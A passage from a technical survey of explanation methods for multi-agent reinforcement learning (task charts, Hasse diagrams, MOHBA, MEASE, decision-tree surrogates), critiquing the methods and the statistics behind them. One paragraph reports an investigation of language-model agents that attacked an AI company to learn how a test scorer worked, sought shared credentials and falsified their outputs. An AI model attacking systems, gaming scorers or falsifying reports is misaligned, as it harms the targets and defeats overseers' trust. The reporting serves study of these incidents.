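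Even with the right probabilities, the path may describe a run that never happened, because the model joins transitions from different episodes wherever their abstract states match. Suppose there is a fourth task, checking the stairs, and the predicates record which robots have finished which tasks. In one episode, the team fights the fire, rescues the victim and then removes the obstacle near the victim. In another, the same robots rescue the victim first, then fight the fire and check the stairs next to it. Both episodes pass through the abstract state "fire out, victim rescued", so the model contains the path fire, victim, stairs, even if the team only ever checks the stairs right after fighting the fire.

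Boggess and colleagues call their summaries sound because every transition in the model matches at least one recorded decision. But this doesn't guarantee that any single episode followed the whole path in a summary. Anyone who has kept the original episodes can search them for one that did.

Finally, a chart can show only what its predicates describe. Without a predicate for collisions, it won't show any, however often the robots collide. Software can choose the predicates, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the results may mean little to people, for example if an algorithm separates "sugar_high" from "sugar_low" at an arbitrary threshold. They have the user choose the predicates, measure how reliable and how interpretable the resulting model is, and try other predicates if the balance is poor. Adding predicates would prevent some of the false joins between episodes but leave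 fewer records for estimating each transition.

### Answers to "when", "why not" and "what"

A chart shows one order of events but not the conditions behind it. The 2022 paper therefore also covers three types of question: when agents do something, why they don't do it in a particular state, and what they do under given conditions. Boggess and colleagues adapted these questions from Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah's 2017 method for a single robot.

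To answer "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", the method divides the abstract states into target states, in which the team sometimes takes a joint action that includes the rescue, and non-target states, in which it never does. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a procedure for simplifying logical formulas, then looks for the shortest formula that is true of every target state and false of every non-target state. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

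A small case shows how this works. Suppose the records contain only four combinations of three predicates:

| Aerial robot detects victim | Ground robot 2 detects victim | Ground robot 1 detects fire | Rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows differ only in whether ground robot 1 detects the fire, so the formula can omit that predicate. Neither of the other two predicates is enough alone, because each also holds in a row without a rescue. The shortest formula is "the aerial robot detects the victim and ground robot 2 detects the victim". Four of the eight possible combinations never occurred, and the algorithm may treat each of those as true or false, whichever makes the formula shorter. The formula can therefore cover situations for which there is no evidence.

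"Why not" questions use the same algorithm, but the only target is the state in the question, and the non-targets are the states in which the agents do perform the action. The formula then describes how that state differs from the non-targets. In the user study, one answer was that two robots didn't remove an obstacle because neither of them had detected it. "What" questions don't need the algorithm. The method finds the states that meet the stated condition and lists the actions the agents take there.

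When Boggess and colleagues directly extended the single-robot method to a team, the answers were poor. For the rescue question, the extended method produced a rule that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. This rule may separate the recorded states correctly, but it is useless as an answer because it brings in two irrelevant tasks and leaves out that a ground robot has to help.

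The solution is a relevance filter built from knowledge a person supplies about each task. For the rescue, the relevant predicates are the two about the victim, and the relevant actions are a rescue by the aerial robot together with one of the ground robots. With the filter, the answer is that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it and either ground robot detect the victim. For "what" questions, the filter keeps only relevant actions and reports the most frequent one. When asked what the aerial robot does on detecting the victim, the system answers without the filter that it "can rescue the victim, move, or wait", and with the filter that it is most likely to rescue the victim.

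The filter also greatly reduces computation, because the worst-case running time of Quine-McCluskey roughly triples with each added variable. Three robots with six predicates each give 18 variables, and 3¹⁸ is about 387 million. Keeping only the two victim predicates leaves six variables, and 3⁶ is 729.

But part of the answer, that the rescue takes an aerial robot and a ground robot, now comes from the person who set up the filter. The filter can also hide mistakes. If a badly trained aerial robot often tries to rescue the victim alone, the filter puts those states into the non-target group because no ground robot joins in. The answer then describes when a joint rescue takes place and omits the failed attempts, which a developer would probably most want to see.

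### Up to 19 agents, and 116 participants

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on search and rescue, a robot warehouse, and a foraging game in which agents collect food. They ran everything on a laptop and stopped any calculation that took more than an hour. Every task chart took less than a second. The times for "when" questions show the effect of the filter:

| Environment | Agents | Abstract states | Without filter | With filter |
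|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | Over 1 hour | 0.03 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | Over 1 hour | 0.07 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | Over 1 hour | 3.9 s |
| Foraging | 4 | 15 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 | Over 1 hour | 0.2 s |

"Why not" questions followed the same pattern, and the unfiltered method failed on the same four cases. The 19-agent result is less impressive than it sounds because that warehouse has only 114 abstract states, far fewer than search and rescue with four robots, and its chart has just two columns. The difficulty depends on both the number of agents and how many combinations of predicates the team reaches.

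In the user study, 116 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, answered multiple-choice questions about search-and-rescue teams. Each participant used a task chart for two questions and an animation of the same path for two others. On average, they answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. However, they rated the charts significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Since both formats showed the same path, the result is evidence that a chart is easier to read than an animation, but it does not show whether the path represents the team's behavior.

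Participants also answered 12 questions using written explanations. On average, they got 5.2 of 6 right with the filtered explanations and 2.3 of 6 with the unfiltered ones, and they rated the filtered ones higher on all seven qualities.

The paper reports these differences with degrees of freedom that don't match the tests it describes. It says both tests were paired t-tests, which compare each participant's two scores. With 116 participants, such a test has 115 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations it uses. But the paper reports t(462) for the charts and t(1390) for the written explanations. These numbers equal 116 × 4 − 2 and 116 × 12 − 2, the degrees of freedom an unpaired test would have if every answer counted as an independent observation.

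Answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who understands one explanation will probably understand the next. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The differences are so large that they would probably be significant under a correct test too, but the reported p-values are unreliable. The later papers don't have this problem, because their degrees of freedom match the number of participants.

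### Asking for a different order

A user who sees the task chart may wonder why the robots don't do things in another order. The 2023 paper by Boggess and colleagues presents a method for answering such questions, for example why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. The user specifies some tasks, which robots should do them and in what order, and the method checks whether the trained team ever behaves that way.

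It first translates the request into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For a list of tasks $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$, the formula is

$$P_{>0}\,[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond\cdots))]$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the formula requires a nonzero probability that the first task happens and the second happens later. A program called a model checker then searches the abstract model for a path that satisfies the formula.

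Finding no path is weak evidence, since the model contains only recorded behavior. The method therefore reruns the team from the states where it had completed the most of the requested order and, among those, from the ones with the fewest records. In the experiments, Boggess and colleagues allowed ten reruns of up to 50 steps. The reruns require more access than the 2022 charts, because the explainer has to place the robots in chosen states and run the policy from there.

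If there is still no matching path, the method explains the first failure, repairs the request and checks again. Suppose a user asks for robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then for robot I to rescue the victim alone, and then for robots II and III to fight the fire. In every recorded state in which the team has removed the obstacle, it has already put out the fire, so the first explanation is that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle. With the tasks reordered, the request fails at the rescue, and the second explanation is that robot I needs robot III's help. Once robot III is added to the rescue, the request is possible and the method stops.

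Each of the four test environments had a possible and an impossible request at every size. The possible requests took between 0.8 and 24.4 seconds, while the impossible ones took from 2.2 seconds to just over two minutes, with the longest time occurring with nine agents.

Finding a path with the model checker doesn't prove that an order is possible, although Boggess and colleagues offer a proof that it does. They argue that because every transition in the path matches a recorded decision, some run must contain them all. But as with the 2022 path, there may be no such run. The path fire, victim, stairs would pass the check even though the team never behaves that way. A "no" can also be wrong, because ten reruns may miss a rare run. The authors acknowledge this when they describe the method, and claim only that the answer holds "with high probability" given enough reruns of sufficient length.

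In a study with 88 people, participants answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with those of an adapted single-agent method. The difference is partly due to the design of the comparison, because the older method explains only the first failure. In the paper's example, participants had to judge a new plan whose flaw was that robot III did not help. Only the new explanation included the information needed to spot this flaw, and the authors note that nobody could have answered correctly without it.

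### Teams without a shared clock

All of this assumes that the explainer has a single record of what the whole team did at each step. Boggess and colleagues drop this assumption in the decentralized paper, where each agent keeps only its own log. They still assume that agents sharing a task finish it at the same moment, which gives their logs some reference points in common.

Each robot's log yields a list of the tasks it completed, in order. Here is a made-up episode, with stairs as an extra task:

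| Robot | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | Obstacle | Stairs |
| Ground robot 2 | Obstacle | Victim |
| Aerial robot | Victim | Fire |

The method combines the lists into a Hasse diagram, a standard way of drawing a partial order, which is an order in which some pairs of items have no fixed sequence. Each node of the diagram is a task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. The construction goes robot by robot:

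1. Ground robot 1 adds two nodes and two arrows, from the start to the obstacle and from the obstacle to the stairs.
2. Ground robot 2 also worked on the obstacle, so its name goes on the existing node. A new arrow leads from the obstacle to the victim.
3. The aerial robot's name goes on the victim node. As this was its first task, the method draws an arrow from the start to the victim, and then another from the victim to the fire.
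4. The method removes every arrow that repeats what a longer route already shows. The arrow from the start to the victim goes, because the route through the obstacle leads there too.

This leaves a chain from the start to the obstacle, the victim and the fire, with a side branch from the obstacle to the stairs. The diagram shows that the team removed the obstacle before it put out the fire. No single log contains this order, since the aerial robot never touched the obstacle and neither ground robot fought the fire. The order can be inferred because ground robot 2 and the aerial robot rescued the victim together, which links their logs. The stairs have no fixed place in the order relative to the victim or the fire.

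The answers to users' questions preserve this uncertainty. If a user asks when the aerial robot and ground robot 2 rescue the victim, the answer lists the obstacle as a condition that "must" hold, because the diagram places it before the rescue. It lists the stairs as a condition that "may" be needed and omits the fire, which came later. In practice, Boggess and colleagues combine the diagrams of many episodes and again use Quine-McCluskey to find the shortest condition, treating uncertain tasks as completed so as not to overlook a possible requirement.

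The team may have cleared the obstacle first out of habit, and it could perhaps have reached the victim another way, so "must" is too strong. If every recorded episode has the same order, the method can't be used to determine whether that order is necessary. A developer with a simulator could test this by starting the team in a state where the obstacle can't be moved and checking whether the team still rescues the victim.

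The label "certain" can also be misleading in answers to "what happens next" questions. The algorithm goes through the diagrams and adds every task that directly follows the one in question to the list of certain successors, and it never removes any. A task that followed directly in only one episode out of 100 would therefore be listed as certain to be completed next. The same task can also be on the list of possible successors if another episode leaves its position open. This seems to have happened in the largest warehouse test, where the answer listed nine certain and eleven possible successors, although only 18 of the 19 tasks could be successors.

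### One hundred episodes, one hundred diagrams

Boggess and colleagues prove that their diagrams are correct, meaning that no path through the diagram contradicts the order in any agent's log, and complete, meaning that each agent's full list of tasks lies on at least one path. Both properties follow quite directly from the construction, since every arrow comes from an agent's log and step 4 only removes arrows that other routes replace. Each diagram also uses a single episode, so unlike the 2022 path, it can't join pieces of different runs.

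For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only an accurate record of what the team did in one episode. To describe the policy in general, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. But when they ran search and rescue 100 times with nine robots and seven tasks, they got 100 different diagrams, so none was the most frequent.

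They point out that the number of arrows in these diagrams took only six different values, and take this as a sign of regularity. It is a weak sign, because two diagrams can have the same number of arrows and put the tasks in opposite orders. A table of task pairs would be more informative. For example, it could show how many of the 100 episodes had the obstacle before the victim, how many had it after, and how many had logs that don't show the order.

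The size comparison has a similar weakness. As a baseline, Boggess and colleagues adapted a single-agent method that draws a separate graph for each agent, showing all the task sequences that agent followed in 100 episodes. The fourth column below, which isn't in their paper, gives the size of one diagram multiplied by 100.

| Environment | Agents, tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in 100 diagrams | Nodes in baseline graphs for 100 episodes |
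|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9, 7 | 8 | 800 | 534 |
| Foraging | 9, 9 | 10 | 1,000 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4, 19 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates | 7, 6 | 7 | 700 | 265 |

The paper concludes from the third and fifth columns that the diagrams are much more compact, but a diagram summarizes one episode and the baseline summarizes 100. A diagram always has one node per task plus one for the start, whatever the agents do. Diagrams of all 100 episodes would take up more space than the baseline, apart from any duplicates, and search and rescue had none. The diagrams still have the advantage of showing which agents worked together, which users of the separate graphs have to work out for themselves.

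The answers to "when" questions do draw on all 100 episodes, so their sizes are easier to compare:

| Environment | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions in baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 8 | 3 | 20 |

In three of the four environments, the new answers are much shorter than the baseline's. The exception is the warehouse answer, which has no definite conditions and 153 possible ones, making it useless. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots working largely asynchronously, and the shape of the diagrams fits that explanation. With 20 nodes and 19 arrows, each task has exactly one arrow leading to it, so once the branches for different robots separate, they never rejoin. The method relies on shared tasks to put different robots' work in order, and these robots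 apparently had few or none that could do so. In such a warehouse, the most useful summary might be that the robots work independently.

These results are for agents with centralized training. The method also worked with agents that trained separately, but their training failed to converge in the larger foraging and warehouse settings, so Boggess and colleagues report results in those domains only for foraging with five agents and five tasks and a warehouse with three robots and four tasks. Even in that small warehouse, the method found no certain conditions for the "when" question and only two uncertain ones.

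### The 2026 user studies

Two small studies tested whether people could use the decentralized summaries and answers. In the first, 20 people correctly answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. As in 2022, participants rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

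Boggess and colleagues showed participants the three most frequent plans with their estimated probabilities, after converting each plan's Hasse diagram into a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules in plain language. Participants never saw the diagrams themselves, so the improvement may come partly from the table and the wording. The display also depends on some plans recurring. In the nine-robot search-and-rescue test, 100 plans each occurred once, so the choice of three to show would have been arbitrary.

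The second study had 21 participants and tested the answers to questions about a team of four robots with four tasks. People did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question, by between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities, and the added "may" conditions didn't slow them down.

However, the baseline answers contained no "may" conditions, and some questions depended on them. In one example, according to the new answer, after robot 2 checks the stairs, the team will rescue the victim and remove the obstacle, and may fight the fire. Participants then had to select every task that "could" come next. Fighting the fire was one of the correct choices, but people with the baseline answer had no way of knowing that.

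## Patterns found in recorded behavior

Boggess and colleagues' method can summarize a team's behavior only after a person has listed the team's tasks and chosen the predicates. This works for a rescue team with three known jobs, but developers often don't know what their agents have learned to do. Some methods therefore find patterns using only the recorded behavior, and people name them afterwards.

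### Three hills and two teams

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple example to show that teams with similar rewards can behave differently. Three agents start in the middle of a flat map, at equal distances from three hills, and each agent earns a reward for climbing any hill. The researchers trained 50 teams separately on this task and compared two with similar final returns. Agent 1 behaved the same way in both teams, but agents 0 and 2 chose different hills.

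Here the difference is harmless because every hill is equally good. In a warehouse, though, two fleets with the same output might send their robots down different aisles, so closing one aisle might severely disrupt only one of the fleets.

To find such differences, Omidshafiei and colleagues developed MOHBA, the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer. It needs only recorded trajectories with the states and actions of all agents, without rewards or labels showing which team produced each trajectory. But it needs many trajectories. For the hills, the researchers collected 25,000 at regular intervals throughout the 50 training runs, so the data also include teams that had barely begun to learn.

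### Codes for the team and for each agent

MOHBA is a type of variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into short codes, called latent variables, and learns to rebuild the data from them. At each of the 50 steps in a trajectory on the hills, each of the three agents has two coordinates and applies a force with two components, which makes about 600 numbers in total. MOHBA compresses them into a joint code $z_\omega$ of four or eight numbers and a code $z_\alpha^i$ of the same length for each agent $i$.

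The model represents behavior as a top-down process. The joint code describes what the whole team is doing and determines the probability of each per-agent code. Each per-agent code then guides a reconstructed policy, $\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_\alpha^i)$, which imitates that agent's choices.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. A trajectory's probability depends on the agents' actions and on how the environment responds to them. The environment's part is the same whatever the model does, so it drops out of the calculation, and MOHBA doesn't need a simulator. Computing the rest exactly would mean summing over all possible codes, so Omidshafiei and colleagues maximize a lower bound instead:

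$$
\begin{aligned}
J={}&\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_\alpha^i)\Big]\\
&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\alpha^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\alpha^i\mid z_\omega)\big)\Big]\\
&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\omega\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $q$ is the distribution of codes that the network assigns after reading the trajectory, and $p$ is the distribution it expects beforehand. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The three lines have different jobs:

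1. The top line is high when the reconstructed policies give a high probability to the actions the agents really took.
2. The middle line compares two estimates of each agent's code, one from the whole trajectory and one from the joint code alone. It penalizes the model when they differ, so the joint code has to carry information about what each agent does.
3. The bottom line keeps the joint codes close to an overall distribution made up of eight bell-shaped clouds, which encourages the codes to form groups.

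The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the two penalties. Omidshafiei and colleagues used small values, 0.0001 and 0.01.

After training, the codes of every trajectory were computed and plotted in two dimensions to look for clusters. In the joint plot for the hills, one cluster contained early runs in which the agents had not yet learned to head for a hill. In another, all three agents went to the top-left hill. In a third, agents 0 and 2 went to the bottom-left hill and agent 1 went to the one on the right. The separate plot for each agent showed three main clusters, one per hill.

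### Three joint behaviors instead of four

A two-agent game shows why the joint code is useful. The map has two circular regions, A and B. Both agents earn 1 per step when both are in A or one is in each region. They earn nothing when both are in B or either is outside the circles. Omidshafiei and colleagues again trained 50 teams and recorded 20,000 trajectories.

Each agent's codes form two clusters, one for going to A and one for going to B. These behaviors can combine in four ways, but the joint codes form only three main clusters: both agents in A, agent 0 in A with agent 1 in B, and agent 0 in B with agent 1 in A. Having both agents in B earns no reward, so trained teams don't settle on it.

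The model can represent this because it doesn't treat the agents' codes as independent. It averages over joint codes:

$$p(z_\alpha^0,z_\alpha^1)=\int p(z_\alpha^0\mid z_\omega)\,p(z_\alpha^1\mid z_\omega)\,p(z_\omega)\,dz_\omega$$

If the three successful combinations are equally common, each agent goes to B in one third of the runs. Someone who studied the agents separately and multiplied these rates would expect both to go to B in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the runs, but this never happens. In MOHBA, each joint code has its own probabilities for the two agents, and no common joint code makes B likely for both.

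A simpler version of the model, without per-agent codes, also finds these three clusters. The two-level version has the advantage of connecting a change in the team to a change in a particular agent. In one training run, the team repeatedly switched between two joint behaviors. The per-agent codes showed that agent 0 had settled on one region while agent 1 kept switching.

### How well the codes describe the records

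Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with this simpler version, the "flat" autoencoder, and with an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) trained to predict the agents' next actions. They measured action-prediction loss, which is the error in reproducing the agents' actions, and cluster spread, which is the average distance between the trajectories in a cluster and the cluster's mean trajectory. Lower is better for both.

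| | Hills: action-prediction loss | Hills: cluster spread | Game: action-prediction loss | Game: cluster spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| **Flat autoencoder** | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| **MOHBA** | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

MOHBA reproduces actions much better than the flat autoencoder on the hills and somewhat better in the game. It groups trajectories no better, so the second level adds little for someone who only wants joint clusters.

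Part of MOHBA's lead in reproducing actions may come from its greater total code length. On the hills, it reconstructs three policies from three codes of four or eight numbers each, 12 or 24 in all, while the flat autoencoder reconstructs three from a single code of four or eight. Omidshafiei and colleagues found that longer codes reproduce actions better, but they didn't compare the two models at the same total length. The LSTM also has a harder task, because it has to predict each action before seeing it, whereas MOHBA's codes summarize the whole run, including the actions MOHBA then reproduces.

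Another test measured how much information the joint code contains about a run. The researchers sorted the hill trajectories into five classes by how far apart the agents ended up, then trained a small network to predict the class from the joint code alone. It classified 54% of the trajectories not used in training correctly, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. With five classes based on the team's total reward, it got 61% right, although MOHBA was given no reward data. The code therefore contains information about both properties, but not enough to classify a large share of runs correctly.

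To see what the classes looked like, the researchers used Shapley values to find the group of codes that mattered most for predicting each class, then looked at the 20 nearest trajectories. In the lowest distance class, the agents hardly moved. In the next class they all climbed one hill, and in the middle class they spread over two. In both of the top classes they covered all three hills, so some of the network's errors may come from confusing classes that barely differ.

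The most realistic test used agents trained by OpenAI, in teams of two hiders and two seekers, in a world with movable boxes and ramps. OpenAI had published policies from four stages of training with human-written labels: "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from each stage, mixed them, and trained MOHBA without the labels. When they colored the resulting points by stage, the clusters matched the labels well, both for the team and for individual agents. The seekers' behavior in the first stage stood out most clearly. Ramp defense was slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, possibly because the seekers have trouble reaching the hiders during both ramp defense and fort building.

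The match between MOHBA's clusters and OpenAI's labels is good evidence that the clusters reflect real differences between policies, but the paper gives no score for the match, so readers have to judge it from the plots. OpenAI also labeled whole stages of training rather than single runs, so MOHBA may have separated the stages by something other than the named strategy, such as how fast the agents moved.

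### What a cluster leaves unexplained

A cluster is a group of similar runs without a description, so someone has to watch a few of them and decide what they have in common. In another of the 2022 tests, four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. One of the clusters MOHBA found had medium returns, and the researchers had to look closely at it to discover that one agent had learned to walk reasonably well while the other three stood still.

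Naming clusters after finding them avoids the risk of choosing the wrong predicates in advance, but two people may describe the same cluster differently, and the method provides no way to tell who is right. A name can also suggest a purpose, as "ramp defense" does, when the cluster only shows that certain movements are similar.

A joint cluster doesn't prove coordination either. On the hills, each agent can earn its reward without help, so a cluster in which agents 0 and 2 go one way and agent 1 goes another probably reflects three separate learning processes that happened to end that way. Even in the two-agent game, an agent may go to B whatever its partner does, because going there worked during training. As with saliency maps, settling this requires moving the partner and rerunning the policy.

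The number of clusters depends partly on the settings. When Omidshafiei and colleagues applied MOHBA to a simulated cheetah, with one agent controlling the front leg and another the back, longer codes tended to produce more joint clusters, and a higher $\beta$ made clusters overlap more. The main groups remained despite these changes, but a count such as "this team has five behaviors" would reflect the settings as much as the team.

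The choice of records matters even more. In the cheetah data, 93% of the trajectories had less than half of the best return, so a map mostly shows teams that ran badly. Most of the datasets mix many teams and stages of training, so their clusters mainly show how policies differ. A trained hill-climbing team always starts from the same place and follows fixed rules, so all of its runs would be the same. To describe one deployed team, a developer would need records of that team in many starting situations, as in hide-and-seek, where the positions of agents and objects were random.

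### From recorded actions to a timetable

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, present a method that produces something closer to a readable explanation. It turns recorded runs into a timetable of what the team does and when. The name stands for Multi-agent Episodic Action Sequence Explanation. Where MOHBA compresses runs into codes that nobody can read directly, MEASE stores them in an "episodic memory", a network whose entries people can read back as sequences of actions. It works in four steps:

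1. The memory stores events. An event is the joint action of all agents at one time step, together with the time. If a new event matches a stored one, the memory reuses that entry; otherwise it creates another.
2. It stores whole episodes as patterns of events, along with the outcome, such as a win or a loss. The signal for each event fades as later events arrive, so its strength shows the order. If signals fade by a tenth per step, an event two steps older than another has 81% of its strength.
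3. To retrieve a strategy, MEASE divides the time into intervals and averages the stored events in each.
4. It keeps only actions that at least a chosen number of agents share, here two, and merges neighboring intervals that have the same actions.

Wai and colleagues trained agents with QMIX, a common MARL algorithm, and then tested MEASE in two settings. In the Vectorized Multi-Agent Simulator, a physics environment, two agents had to get through a barrier together and three had to balance a ball on a platform. In scenarios based on StarCraft II, four tanks fought an enemy group while heading for one target or passing through eight points on a larger map.

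| Task | Agents | Recorded events | Distinct events | Stored episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 2 | 100,000 | 3,405 | 149 |
| Ball | 3 | 99,964 | 3,883 | 59 |
| Tanks, one target | 4 | 37,647 | 8,012 | 48 |
| Tanks, eight points | 4 | 44,500 | 17,608 | 58 |

The paper reports recording 1,000 episodes per task. That doesn't fit the last row well, because it would mean an average of about 45 steps per episode, and the winning episode printed in the paper for this task lasts 254 steps.

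Reducing 1,000 episodes to about 50 is useful only if the merged episodes are alike, and the test for similarity was loose. MEASE compares episodes by the cosine of the angle between their patterns, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. Wai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25. If all signals were equally strong, two episodes of the same length would meet it with a quarter of their events in common. The memory can then blend the new episode into the stored one. The result, like the most probable path in the 2022 robot charts, may be a sequence that no team followed.

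For the tanks with one target, MEASE produced this timetable:

| Steps | Shared actions | Interpretation by Wai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Move west | Away from the enemies |
| 4–6 | Move south; move north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | Move west | Away from the enemies |
| 10–12 | Move east | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemy 1, then 4, 2 and 3 | Concentrate fire on one enemy at a time |

This is much easier to follow than a plot of codes. But people still supplied the names in the right-hand column, and the timetable doesn't show which tanks went north and which south. The rule that at least two agents must share an action also removes anything one agent does alone. In the search-and-rescue example, the aerial robot's work on the fire would be left out. The method suits teams of interchangeable agents, which Wai and colleagues assume, better than teams whose members have different roles.

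The timetable also omits the circumstances of each action, because MEASE records actions, times and outcomes but no states. For example, *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applied an earlier version of the method to the eight-point task. The method condensed 254 steps into 60 intervals, and the final timetable had 26 lines. The same timetable appears in the 2026 paper with the enemies renumbered. From step 77 on, every line includes "no action" for some of the tanks. In the StarCraft challenge this usually means that a unit is dead, so the team had probably lost at least two of its four tanks, but the timetable doesn't show this.

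### Running the explanation as a plan

Wai and colleagues tested their timetable for the single-target battle by having the tanks follow it in place of their trained policies. Over ten sets of 1,000 episodes, the tanks won 93.2% of the time. The original team won 93.7%, so the timetable did almost exactly as well. (The paper's abstract describes this as 93% of the original performance, but the ratio is above 99%.)

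The researchers then changed parts of the timetable. When the tanks spread west and north instead of south and north at step 4, the win rate fell to 88.1%. When some went north at step 8 instead of all going west, it fell to 69.9%. When the tanks didn't spread out at all, they won 19.8% of their battles. It would be hard to tell from watching a recording, but the spreading move is therefore essential to the plan.

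These results show that the timetable is a good plan. They are weaker evidence that it describes what the trained agents do, because teams can win equally often in different ways, just as the two teams on the hills earned similar returns. Comparing the timetable with the agents' recorded actions step by step would be more convincing. The trained agents can also respond to what they see, unlike tanks that follow a fixed plan. If the agents failed to spread out at step 4, they might correct this at step 5.

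The battle also suited a fixed timetable. Wai and colleagues classify the StarCraft tasks as having little randomness, so a plan that works once will probably work again. In the ball and barrier tasks, the objects start in random places, and the right move at step 20 depends on where they are. A fixed timetable would probably do much worse there, but the paper reports no such test.

In the 2026 user study, 31 people watched ten recorded battles, each first without an explanation and then with one, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0. In the 2024 study, overall agreement that the explanations were good was 86.67% for the simple battle and 83.33% for the eight-point task. Boggess and colleagues asked participants questions with right and wrong answers, but neither of these studies included such questions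 or compared its explanations with those of another method. Participants in the 2026 study rated whether the explanation contained accurate information, which they could judge only from the video. The ratings show that people liked the timetables but do not show whether they understood the agents better.

### Two kinds of record, two kinds of answer

MOHBA and MEASE are both model-agnostic and both start from recorded behavior, but they need different information and answer different questions.

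| | MOHBA | MEASE |
|---|---|---|
| **Records** | States and actions of all agents | Actions from a fixed list, times and outcomes |
| **Result** | Clusters of similar runs | A timetable of shared actions |
| **Individual agents** | A separate code for each agent | Not identified |
| **What people add** | A name for each cluster | A tactical interpretation |
| **Main test** | Error in reproducing recorded actions | Win rate when agents follow the timetable |

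MOHBA is better for finding whether a team, or a collection of teams, has several ways of behaving, while MEASE is better for showing the order of events within one of them. A developer could use MOHBA first and then build a timetable for each cluster, which would reduce the risk of mixing dissimilar runs, although neither paper tries this. Both methods assume a single record of what all agents did at each step, so they would need changes to work for the teams without a shared clock that Boggess and colleagues studied in 2025.

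Neither method shows why the agents act as they do. Logs of positions and movements contain no reasons, but the records of language-model agents often include written reasoning. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents, some 700 of which had taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the month before. The agents were separate copies of language models working on test tasks, not a standard MARL team trained together for a shared reward. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked,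 rather than to steal the answers. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks or obtaining shared credentials. The conclusion is tentative because the records were incomplete and about 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had falsified. The three investigators also had far too much text to read in six days, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

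## Rules and decision trees that imitate the agents

MOHBA and MEASE describe what a team does, but neither gives the conditions under which an agent picks one action over another. A surrogate, a readable imitation of an agent, can supply those conditions. How much people learn about an agent from its surrogate depends on the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the agent's behavior. For a team, it also depends on joint fidelity, or how closely the surrogates together match the agents' combined behavior.

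### Fit, run, correct

A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in an action. A small tree for the aerial rescue robot might first test whether the robot has detected the victim. If it hasn't, the action is to keep searching. If it has, a second test checks whether a ground robot is next to the victim, and the action is to rescue or to wait. A tree with two levels of tests has at most four endpoints, called leaves, and a tree with six levels has at most 64.

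The easiest way to make such a tree is to record the agent's actions in many states and use them as labels for supervised learning. However, the tree's errors can build up when it runs in place of the agent. For example, if the tree turns the aerial robot one cell too early, the robot may end up behind a wall where the trained robot never goes. The recorded data has no examples from there, so the tree's next choice is little better than a guess.

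VIPER, a 2018 method for single agents, adds a correction step. Later work on teams builds on it, starting with Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, who describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the original agent instead.
2. Query the original agent for the action it would take in each of those states.
3. Add these pairs to the ones from earlier rounds.
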